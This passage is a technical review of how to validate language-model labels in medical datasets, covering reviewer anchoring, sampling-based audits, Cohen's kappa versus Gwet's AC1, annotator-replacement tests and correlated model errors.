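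With only two people in each group, part of the difference may come from the individual reviewers. The rise in agreement is also hard to interpret, because two reviewers who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree with each other. Lu and colleagues don't give separate results for the patients GPT-4o got wrong, which would have shown how often it misled the reviewers.

Other experiments did measure anchoring, the pull towards a suggested answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced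 ones.

The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected a wrong one after good advice. Giving their own estimate first may have protected them, although the task is too different from the mammogram study's for a direct comparison.

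The design of the review form can also affect how many errors reviewers catch. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people check AI-generated entries in tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for every entry they marked wrong, they marked fewer errors and missed more. A form that requires one click to accept an answer but a paragraph of explanation to reject it could easily have the same effect.

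Anchoring is especially harmful when the reviewers' answers are the reference standard, because the model's suggestions then affect the labels it is scored against. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 paid online workers, who labelled themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Five workers labelled each of 200 quotations, and the majority decided the final label. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely from changes in the human labels. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but the workers were more confident with them.

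Those labels were a matter of interpretation, and the workers were not experts. Reviewers may be less easily influenced when they are labeling facts in a medical document. Chow and colleagues had pathologists label 893 reports with a model's draft and a subset of 196 without it. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, and Chow and colleagues concluded that the draft had not systematically anchored the pathologists.

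However, similar levels of agreement do not always mean similar labels. For *IndoHotelABSA*, a collection of Indonesian hotel reviews, three people labelled 100 reviews again without the model's draft. They agreed even more than before, but their new labels differed from the earlier, settled ones in 19% of cases. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference, since the three were almost unanimous without the draft. A team that wants to test for anchoring should compare the labels as well as the kappas.

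Showing reviewers the model's answer is reasonable when the aim is to produce the best possible labels. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found assisted review faster and at least as accurate, with gains on details such as a family history of cancer, which a person reading many notes can easily miss. When the aim is to measure the model, reviewers should first decide without seeing its answer. They can then read the passage the model quoted and record a second answer. If the model scores much higher against the second set of answers, someone needs to check whether the reviewers had overlooked things or were just persuaded by the model.

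### The ophthalmology and brain-scan reviews

In *A decade of artificial intelligence research in ophthalmology*, GPT-5-mini kept 12,911 of 33,691 papers, or about 38%. Two reviewers independently checked a random sample of 200 papers without seeing the model's answers, and settled their differences by discussion. If 38% of the sample was eligible, it contained about 77 eligible papers, which is enough to measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within about seven percentage points either way.

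The second check, which measured precision, found that two of 100 papers the model had included were wrong. The interval for the error rate is 0.6% to 7%, or about 70 to 900 wrong papers in the full set. The reviewers used the other 98 papers to check the model's labels for disease, type of AI and so on. That sample was too small to check the rarest labels. For example, only 72 papers in the full set had the label "foundation model" (a large, general-purpose AI model), so a random 98 would probably contain one or none.

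The researchers therefore read all 72, along with every paper in each category with fewer than 50, and found that at most 4% of the labels in any of these categories were wrong. *A decade of artificial intelligence research in ophthalmology* does not describe a search for papers that should have had a rare label but did not. If just 1% of the 8,180 papers labelled "deep learning" were really about foundation models, the model would have missed 82, more than it found. To rule that out by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 300 of the 8,180 papers and find no misses. It would probably be quicker to search the abstracts for terms such as "foundation model" and "pre-trained", read all the matches, and sample from the rest.

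In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, Vishwanathan, Wasserthal and colleagues (2026) wanted to establish the usual size of the brain's fluid-filled spaces at each age, so they had to exclude scans that showed disease. They used a German-language version of Llama 3 70B to check 9,622 radiology reports for five kinds of abnormality. One doctor then reviewed 471 randomly selected reports without seeing the model's answers. The confidence intervals below use Wilson's formula.

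| Abnormality | Reports with it | Found by the model | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 58 | 53 | 91% (81% to 96%) | 97.5% |
| Damaged brain tissue | 85 | 73 | 86% (77% to 92%) | 96.6% |
| Tumours and other masses | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) | 96.8% |
| Enlarged fluid spaces | 57 | 55 | 96% (88% to 99%) | 99.2% |
| White-matter changes | 69 | 69 | 100% (95% to 100%) | 97.9% |

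The accuracy figures are all high, but the model missed nearly one in five reports of a mass. Vishwanathan and colleagues note that those four misses are under 1% of the 471 reports. That rate may be good enough for their purpose, but it is low partly because most of the patients had no mass. This review was larger than the ophthalmology one and gives a separate result for each abnormality, but it relied on one doctor, so there was no second opinion to reveal that doctor's mistakes.

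The model also used two steps to screen 210,761 summaries from the patients' hospital records for dementia and other brain disease. This time, a radiology resident checked a stratified sample of 100.

| Model's decision | Summaries | Reviewed | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at the first step | 192,829 | 25 | 23 |
| Negative at the second step | 10,895 | 25 | 25 |
| Positive | 7,037 | 50 | 43 |

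The study reports a sensitivity of 96%, because the model found 43 of the 45 relevant summaries in the sample. That calculation ignores the sizes of the three groups. Each summary reviewed from the first group stands for about 7,700 others, so the two misses there imply roughly 15,400 misses in the full set, compared with about 6,050 relevant summaries that the model found. The reweighted sensitivity is 28%. Because the estimate of misses is based on only 25 summaries, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 11% to 59%.

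Patient screening was probably much better than that, because one positive summary was enough to exclude a patient and most patients had many summaries. Someone with dementia would stay in the study only if the model missed every mention of it. The audit can't show how often that happened, since it sampled summaries and not patients. To find out, Vishwanathan and colleagues could have drawn a random sample of the patients they kept and had someone read each one's full record.

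## Measuring agreement between model and reviewers

Each case in the test sample has two answers, one from the model and one from the reviewers. Observed agreement, the share of cases where the two answers match, can be high even when the model has missed most of the cases that matter. Cohen's kappa and alternative statistics are meant to correct for this, but they can give very different figures for the same answers.

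### Kappa from a real table

In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) created synthetic cases of patients with rare diseases to train a diagnostic system. A program built on experts' rules generated sets of symptoms, and language models turned each set into a chat between a patient and a doctor.

Third-year medical students then read 651 chats and judged whether a given rare disease was a possible diagnosis. The expected answer was yes for 578 of them. For the other 73, the researchers had deliberately chosen a disease that the symptoms should rule out, so that the students could not just answer yes every time. The students agreed with 90.48% of the expected positives and 73.97% of the expected negatives, which gives these counts:

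| | Students: possible | Students: not possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected: possible | 523 | 55 | 578 |
| Expected: not possible | 19 | 54 | 73 |
| Total | 542 | 109 | 651 |

Observed agreement is (523 + 54) / 651, or 88.6%. To calculate kappa, we also need the agreement that would arise if the two sets of answers were unrelated but kept the same totals. The expected answer was "possible" for 578 of the 651 chats, and the students answered "possible" for 542. Multiplying those two shares gives the chance that both answers would be "possible", and the same step for "not possible" gives the rest:

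```
expected agreement = (578/651 × 542/651) + (73/651 × 109/651) = 0.758

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)
      = (0.886 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758)
      = 0.53
```

Chance alone would produce 75.8% agreement, so the largest possible improvement over chance is 24.2 points. The students' agreement was 12.8 points above chance, or 53% of that possible improvement, which gives a kappa of 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

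The true figure may be slightly lower, because the researchers required a second reading only when the first reader disagreed with the expected answer.

### How prevalence moves kappa

Schumacher and colleagues chose to make about one chat in nine a negative. With a different mix, the same students would have had a different kappa, even if they had judged each kind of chat just as accurately:

| Share of chats with a ruled-out disease | Observed agreement | Kappa |
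|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.12 |
| 11% (the actual mix) | 89% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 |

The first row has the highest agreement but the lowest kappa. It has so few true negatives that about 13 of every 14 "not possible" answers would be mistakes.

Kappa also changes with prevalence, even when the rate of agreement stays the same. Suppose a model and a reviewer each label 1,000 case reports as rare or not rare, disagree on 50 of them, and apply the label "rare" to the same number of reports.

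| Each marks as rare | Both mark as rare | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 175 | 68% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 25 | 90.5% | 0.47 |
| 25 | 0 | 95.1% | −0.03 |

Observed agreement is 95% in every row. In the third row, though, the reviewer agrees with only half of the model's "rare" labels. In the last row, no report has a "rare" label from both the model and the reviewer.

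### The dispute over kappa

Many statisticians consider this behaviour a fault. In *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, Gwet credits two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti with showing that kappa can be unduly low when raters agree almost perfectly, which became known as the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. In most screening and labelling tasks, one outcome exceeds that share.

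One proposed remedy is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two categories, it always sets expected agreement at 50%. Another is AC1, which Gwet introduced in the early 2000s:

```
PABAK = 2 × observed − 1

AC1 = (observed − γ) / (1 − γ),   where γ = 2π(1 − π)
```

Here π is the share of cases marked positive, averaged over the two raters. Gwet reasons that raters are sure about some cases and guess on others, and that only the guesses can agree by chance. AC1 estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the raters use the two labels. If they call nearly everything "not rare", that estimate is close to zero.

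| Ratings | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 651 synthetic chats | 88.6% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 reports, each rater marks 500 rare | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 reports, each rater marks 50 rare | 95% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 reports, each rater marks 25 rare, none shared | 95% | −0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

PABAK is observed agreement on another scale, so it adds no information. AC1 is highest in the last row, where the raters never agree that a case is rare. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found the same pattern. When all the agreement was on one of the two labels, kappa was negative and AC1 was close to observed agreement.

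Vach and Gerke (2023) defend kappa in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They note that two raters who each mark 90% of cases positive must agree on at least 80% of cases, and that at this minimum kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is 0.76. They also point out that γ, the term AC1 subtracts from observed agreement, is an odd choice because it is the *disagreement* expected from two unrelated raters with the same marking rate. They leave open whether AC1 could have some other use, with its own scale of interpretation.

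For a dataset of rare diseases, the defence is persuasive. A model that finds the wrong rare cases is a bad model, and kappa falls when that happens. But a low kappa doesn't reveal which label caused the trouble. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends giving agreement separately for positive and negative ratings:

```
specific agreement on a label = 2 × cases both raters gave it
                                -----------------------------------------
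                                total for rater 1 + total for rater 2
```

For the synthetic chats, specific agreement is 93% on "possible" and 59% on "not possible". These two figures show that agreement is weaker on "not possible", which neither 0.53 nor 0.85 shows. Publishing the full two-by-two table is even better, since readers can then calculate any coefficient they prefer.

### AC1 on a reporting checklist

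Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, chose AC1 to avoid the paradox. They studied STROBE, a 22-item checklist of what a paper on an observational study should report. Five human reviewers, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro applied it to 17 rheumatology papers, answering yes, no or not applicable to each item. The researchers also used the checklists that the papers' authors had completed.

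Overall agreement was 85.0% and AC1 was 0.826, which the study calls "almost perfect". If AC1 was calculated with the three possible answers as separate categories, these two figures imply a multi-rater kappa of roughly 0.45.

The overall figure also combines several kinds of comparison. Eight sets of answers make 28 pairs, and only ten of them compare a model with one of the human reviewers. The rest include comparisons between people and between the two models.

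Agreement varied widely between items. The models agreed perfectly with every reviewer (AC1 = 1) on whether a paper stated its objectives. If everyone answered yes for all 17 papers, kappa couldn't be calculated, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Unanimous yes answers also can't show whether a model would notice missing objectives. On whether a paper explained how it dealt with patients lost to follow-up, AC1 between Gemini 3 Pro and the senior reviewer was −0.252. Bilgin and colleagues suspect that the models looked for an explicit statement, while an experienced reader could work out the answer from a table or flowchart. Seventeen papers are too few to measure agreement on one item precisely, but a reader who saw only the overall figure of 0.826 would have missed this disagreement.

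### Ordered categories, several raters and lists

Some labels have a natural order. The extraction prompt for the man with back pain had three statuses: confirmed, probable and no diagnosis. Ordinary kappa treats all confusions between them as equally serious. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to answers that are further apart:

```
weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)
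```

With quadratic weights, the usual choice, the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two statuses. Confusing "confirmed" with "probable" has a penalty of 1, and confusing "confirmed" with "no diagnosis" has a penalty of 4. Suppose a model and a reviewer label the same 100 reports, each marking 60 "confirmed", 25 "probable" and 15 "no diagnosis", and they disagree on 16. Ordinary kappa is 0.71 regardless of which statuses they confuse. Weighted kappa is 0.85 if all 16 disagreements are between neighbouring statuses, and 0.42 if they are all between "confirmed" and "no diagnosis".

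Weighted kappa does not show whether a model is too strict or too lenient, but comparing average grades does, and it is easy. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of diagnosis from microscope images, automatically gives full credit for the right disease and half credit for a related one. The automatic grades exactly matched blinded grades on 80.5% of 297 answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. But the automatic grades averaged 0.32 and the blinded grades averaged 0.49, so the automatic marking was too strict.

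With more than two raters, researchers can use Fleiss's kappa if every case has the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also works when some ratings are missing, as often happens when a group of reviewers shares out the reading. It is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement. Here is a very small invented example:

| Report | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
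| 1 | rare | rare | |
| 2 | not rare | | not rare |
| 3 | rare | not rare | not rare |
| 4 | | not rare | not rare |

On average, each of the nine ratings differs from 22% of the other ratings of the same report and from 50% of all the other ratings in the table. Alpha is 1 − 0.22 / 0.50, or about 0.56. It also has versions for ordered categories.

None of these coefficients suits a free list. Suppose a reviewer lists the man's current and past conditions as spinal brucellosis, diabetes and prostate cancer, while the model lists spinal brucellosis, diabetes and spinal tuberculosis. Counting the thousands of diseases on neither list as agreements would inflate the score, as with the blank fields in the sarcoma study. F1 and the Jaccard index ignore them:

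```
F1      = 2 × shared items / (items on list 1 + items on list 2) = 4/6 = 0.67
Jaccard = shared items / different items on either list          = 2/4 = 0.50
```

F1 has the same formula as specific agreement on a positive label. Before calculating either measure, researchers have to match different names for the same disease, or "pulseless disease" and "Takayasu arteritis" will count as two errors. Neither measure corrects for chance agreement, which matters more when there are few labels to choose from. *Measuring agreement among several raters* extends Fleiss's kappa to cases that can belong to more than one category.

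| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Observed agreement, PABAK | How often do two raters give the same answer? |
| Specific agreement | When one rater marks a case rare, how often does the other? |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed what the raters' marking rates would produce by chance? |
| AC1 | How far does agreement exceed what guessing on some of the cases would produce? |
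| Weighted kappa | How close are two raters on an ordered scale, compared with chance? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How consistent are several raters, even if some ratings are missing? |
| F1, Jaccard index | How much do two lists have in common? |

### "Moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect"

Papers often translate kappa into words from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Grade |
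|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their scale was arbitrary but thought it a useful guide. The cutoff at a kappa of 0.60 does not mark any distinct change in the data. A scale from 1981 uses different cutoffs and labels any kappa of 0.75 or higher "excellent".

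The grades also ignore prevalence. In the three mixes of synthetic chats above, equally accurate students would earn "slight", "moderate" and "substantial". Sampling error can move a result across a boundary too. The standard error of kappa is roughly:

```
√( observed × (1 − observed) / n ) / (1 − expected)
```

For the 651 chats, this gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.63, which covers two grades. With 100 chats and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.27 to 0.79, or from "fair" to "substantial".

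Using the scale for AC1 is worse, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, one of four pairs of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. The "almost perfect" in the STROBE study also comes from using the scale this way.

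In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026), kappa between models and people ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 on one set of papers with an early version of a checklist, and from 0.41 to 0.72 across three sets with a revised version. The second range is "moderate to substantial" agreement, though 0.41 is the lowest value that counts as moderate. The increase is more informative, since it suggests that the wording of the questions had caused some of the disagreement.

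*Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, uses the grades more carefully, only as descriptions. It evaluates the model's labels by weighted kappa and by the size and direction of the model's errors.

### Typical values in healthcare

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies in which a language model judged the output of an AI system. They compared results from the studies that had checked the model against human experts:

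| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |

The two medians come from different sets of studies, so their closeness does not mean that correcting for chance makes little difference. The ten studies out of 134 that reported a kappa may also be a favourable selection, since researchers have less reason to publish a poor one. RareLens's kappa of 0.98 is above the whole range.

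One study in the review had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which Li and colleagues use to illustrate what happens when one category dominates. But if there were only two categories, a dominant one isn't needed to explain the gap between the two figures, because two raters who each used both labels half the time would have a kappa of 0.60 at 80% agreement.

The weakest results are the most relevant to disease matching. The lowest observed agreement, 0.66, was on a task where GPT-5.2 judged whether a medical term was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, but kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A model that recognises correct matches may therefore still be poor at rejecting wrong ones, so a test sample needs enough wrong matches to show this.

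Average agreement can hide differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models as judges of chatbot replies to people with psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1. A case-report project should likewise report agreement separately for each label or field.

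### How well people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.60 between a model and a reviewer is hard to interpret without the kappa between two reviewers. The two people who screened physiotherapy trials for Kwok and colleagues had a kappa of 0.48. A model that reached 0.60 with each of them would agree with each reviewer more than they agreed with each other, but 0.60 would be a bad result if two reviewers reached 0.95 on the same task.

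People do not always agree with their own earlier answers. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators answered some questions twice, knowingly or not, and their two answers matched 82% of the time (weighted kappa 0.69). The average weighted kappa between different annotators was 0.59. Both figures pool several aspects of quality, and according to the study, pooling produced a higher figure between annotators than the average of the separate aspects. Models and people should therefore also be compared one aspect at a time.

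This comparison is easy to make unfairly. Suppose two reviewers and a model are each right on 90% of cases, their errors are unrelated, and half the cases are rare.

| Comparison | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with the other | 82% | 0.64 |
| The model with one reviewer | 82% | 0.64 |
| The model with a perfectly adjudicated standard | 90% | 0.80 |

Reporting the model's 0.80 beside the reviewers' 0.64 would make the model look better than the reviewers, although all three are equally accurate. A fair comparison would measure the model against each reviewer's original answers, which is another reason to save them. A looser standard of agreement can make a model look better still. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, a model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

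High prevalence can also make a model look better than human reviewers. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a model's annotations of 25 records of AI systems doing research. The experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the model 95.7% of the time. But kappa between the experts was only 0.067, because nearly all the labels were "correct". That kappa and the 92.6% agreement imply that each expert chose "correct" about 96% of the time, so a reviewer who always chose "correct" would have agreed with them about as often as the model did.

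### Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches a group of reviewers about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three reviewers and usually 50 to 100 cases.

Suppose reviewers A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 reports. The test first sets A aside and compares how well A and the model match B and C's labels on each report. Say A matches them better on 12 reports, the model does on 8, and the two tie on 80. Ties count for both, so A does at least as well as the model on 92% of reports, and the model does at least as well as A on 88%.

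A is ahead by 4 points. The test then allows for the model being cheaper, by letting the reviewer lead by up to a margin called ε (epsilon). Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A statistical test checks whether A's lead is clearly smaller than ε:

```
t = (A's lead − ε) / standard error

ε = 0.2:  t = (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.045 = −3.6   clearly smaller
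ε = 0.1:  t = (0.04 − 0.1) / 0.045 = −1.3   not clearly smaller
```

With the margin for experts, the model wins against A. The researchers repeat the procedure for B and C and correct for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

As the example shows, the choice of ε matters a lot. A model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and ε is largest for experts because their time costs the most. An ε of 0.2 is hard to justify for a label that affects drug safety.

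Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all since replaced, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also differed within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed when judging colour but struggled with shape.

The basic test has a serious weakness for rare labels. If 5 of the 100 reports concerned a rare disease and the three reviewers agreed on every report, a model that always answered "not rare" would tie with each reviewer on 95 reports and lose on 5. Each reviewer would lead by only 5 points, so the model would pass with any of the three margins. The study includes a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a case-report project would nearly always need.

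*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The test draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the model's answer, and measures how much alpha changes. It repeats this on many random resamples of the cases. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If alpha is 0.70 among people, for example, disagreement is 0.30, and alpha with the model included has to stay above 0.67. The model passes only if it stays within the limit in at least about 95% of the resamples. If the reviewers agree perfectly, the limit allows no drop in alpha, so the model that always answers "not rare" would fail.

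This test does not require the same people to read every case, so it suits projects that divide the work among many reviewers. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). When Omar and colleagues picked the best of several prompting methods for each combination, the number rose to 95 (47%), although some of that rise may be luck. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when alpha among people is below 0.2, because there is too little agreement for the model to preserve.

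Passing either test means a model can stand in for one reviewer at an acceptable loss. It does not show that the labels are correct, since a model that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers will agree with them closely. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* similarly warns that kappa can indicate accuracy only under certain conditions and may mislead if the two raters' errors are related.

Many case-report projects could not run either test on the data they collect. They have two reviewers and a third person who reads only the disputed cases, so most cases have just two human answers. These projects could try either test if the third person read 100 randomly chosen cases in full before seeing the other answers.

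## Errors that a high agreement figure can miss

A model and human reviewers can agree on 98% of a test sample even if the dataset is missing thousands of suitable reports or the model mislabels one disease almost half the time. A larger sample would expose some of these errors, but no sample size would reveal the ones that reviewers miss because they either never see the affected cases or make the same mistake as the model.

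### The 84,505 reports that MedCaseReasoning rejected

Wu and colleagues built the diagnostic test cases in MedCaseReasoning from open-access case reports published between 2005 and April 2025. A fair test case must give a doctor enough information to work out the diagnosis, so they looked for reports with a differential diagnosis, a discussion that weighs several possible diagnoses.

| Condition for staying in | Applied by | Rejected | Left |
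|---|---|---|---|
| Free to read and catalogued as a case report | Database search | | 98,994 |
| Contains the word "differential" | Text search | 70,681 | 28,313 |
| Is thorough enough, discusses at least two alternatives and states a final diagnosis | OpenAI's o4-mini | 8,885 | 19,428 |
| Yields a test case that is plausible and faithful to the article | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,939 | 14,489 |

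Four physicians then reviewed 100 random cases from the final 14,489 and answered three questions about each:

| Question | Approved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case free of invented details? | 98% | 95% to 100% |
| Is the diagnosis faithful to the article, and could a reader reasonably infer it? | 92% | 86% to 97% |
| Are the reasoning steps faithful and clinically relevant? | 93% | 88% to 98% |

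This is good evidence that most of the accepted cases are sound, although a failure rate of 8% on the second question would mean about 1,160 doubtful cases in the full set. It provides no evidence about the 84,505 rejected reports. The invented report on the man with back pain shows how a good report could be wrongly rejected. His doctors worked through several diagnoses, which is the kind of reasoning Wu and colleagues wanted, but the report never uses the word "differential". The last filter may have a different bias, because doctors write up unusual patients and a model that removes implausible cases may remove some of the most unusual ones.

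Reviewing more of the accepted cases would not reveal these losses. Wu and colleagues had physicians check only the final output because, they explain, having experts verify every step would have been prohibitively expensive. A smaller check of the rejected reports might have been affordable. At the 10 to 20 minutes per case that the physicians reported, reading 100 reports from each of the three rejected groups would have taken 50 to 100 hours. Even if none of the 100 reports rejected by the text search had been suitable, that step could still have lost about 2,100 good reports. Without any check, the size of the loss is unknown.

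*PMOA-TTS* (2025), another collection of case reports, tested its filter for both wrongly accepted documents and missed case reports. Every document that the model pipeline accepted in the test was a single-patient case report. The F1 scores, between 0.94 and 1 depending on the diagnosis, imply that the pipeline also found between 89% and 100% of such reports.

Even a review of every accepted case cannot find good cases that were wrongly rejected. For *MedReaMM* (2026), a diagnostic test that includes images, people reviewed all 1,527 cases that an automated pipeline had selected and kept only 625. Most of the others either revealed the diagnosis or did not contain enough information to reach it. The review greatly improved the dataset, but it did not cover the cases the pipeline had rejected. The human audit in *MedBenchAgent* (2026) likewise drew only on the 16,248 test questions that automatic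 checks had accepted. The sarcoma study has the same problem on a smaller scale, because reviewers did not check the blank fields for missed answers.

### Mistakes that models share

In MedCaseReasoning, o4-mini wrote the test cases and scored them for the first model filter. It later judged whether other models' reasoning covered the points the doctors had made. If o4-mini tends to mistake an abandoned diagnosis for the final one, it could make that error when writing a case and miss it when grading. Wu and colleagues used Gemini for the last filter "to avoid model blind spots". They also had a physician check 89 of o4-mini's grading decisions, and 84 were correct.

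A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

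Random guessing is a rather low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The answer key can also be wrong. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models tested missed the same 107 medical questions. One referred to a figure that was not in the dataset, and another had corrupted text in the option marked correct. No clinician has reviewed the 107, so the number of faulty questions is unknown. Faulty questions could explain part of the overlap in the best models' errors, since mistakes in the key would account for a larger share of the answers those models are marked wrong on.

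Results from 2026 still suggest that shared mistakes are common:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
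- Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, had groups of three models vote on 200 radiology questions. All three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, and the votes were on average less accurate than the best model in each group.

One of the groups that Wind and colleagues tested combined models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. When the models answered from memory, the group got 27 questions wrong, and the models were unanimous on 9 of those. In another test, each question came with a clinician's explanation of the answer and one distracting sentence, which is closer to extracting facts from a case report. The group got only 9 questions wrong in that test, but the models were still unanimous on 4 of them.

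Adding a model from a second family therefore helps, but much less than adding a second independent reader would. In Kim and colleagues' larger set, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the overlap remained when the models had neither in common. In the Cochrane test, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed many of the same eligible abstracts even though they came from different developers.

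Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to score other models. This method overrated less accurate models, especially those from the scoring model's developer, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever the scoring model had made the same mistake. It also underrated models that were better than the scoring model. Li and colleagues list shared failures among the risks of using models as judges in healthcare.

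If people review only the cases on which models disagree, they will miss the errors that the models share. Suppose two models agree on 95,000 of 100,000 labels and are both wrong on 2% of those. People could settle all 5,000 disagreements perfectly and still leave 1,900 errors in the dataset. A blinded human review of random cases will include shared errors in proportion to how common they are. A random sample of 200 agreed cases would contain about four, enough to reveal the problem. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) treats agreement among its three labelling models as a measure of consistency and relies on human validation for correctness.

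### Failure in a small group

Suppose a model labels 100,000 case reports with 98% accuracy, but is right on only 60% of the 3,000 reports about one disease. Its accuracy on the rest must be:

```
(0.98 − 0.03 × 0.60) / 0.97 = 0.992
```

| Reports | Number | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the disease | 3,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| All others | 97,000 | 99.2% | 800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 98% | 2,000 |

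One disease accounts for only 3% of the reports but 60% of the errors. Anyone who used the dataset to study that disease would be relying on labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

A random sample of 200 reports would contain about six on the disease, two or three of them mislabeled. About one such sample in eleven would contain no mislabeled reports on the disease. In the other samples, reviewers would see perhaps four errors in all and might not notice that two concerned the same disease. Even if they did, two errors in six reports would give a 95% interval of 30% to 90% for accuracy on that disease. Reviewing 100 reports on it would narrow the interval to about 50% to 69%. A simple random sample would need about 3,300 reports to include that many, so researchers have to sample reports on the disease separately.

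Reviewers should not use the model's own labels to define the group of reports they check. If the model mistakes a case of Takayasu arteritis for a shoulder complaint, a sample of the reports it labelled Takayasu arteritis will miss the error. A text search for the disease's names would find the report. Reviewers can also group reports by journal, language, patient age or length, as long as this information doesn't come from the model being tested.

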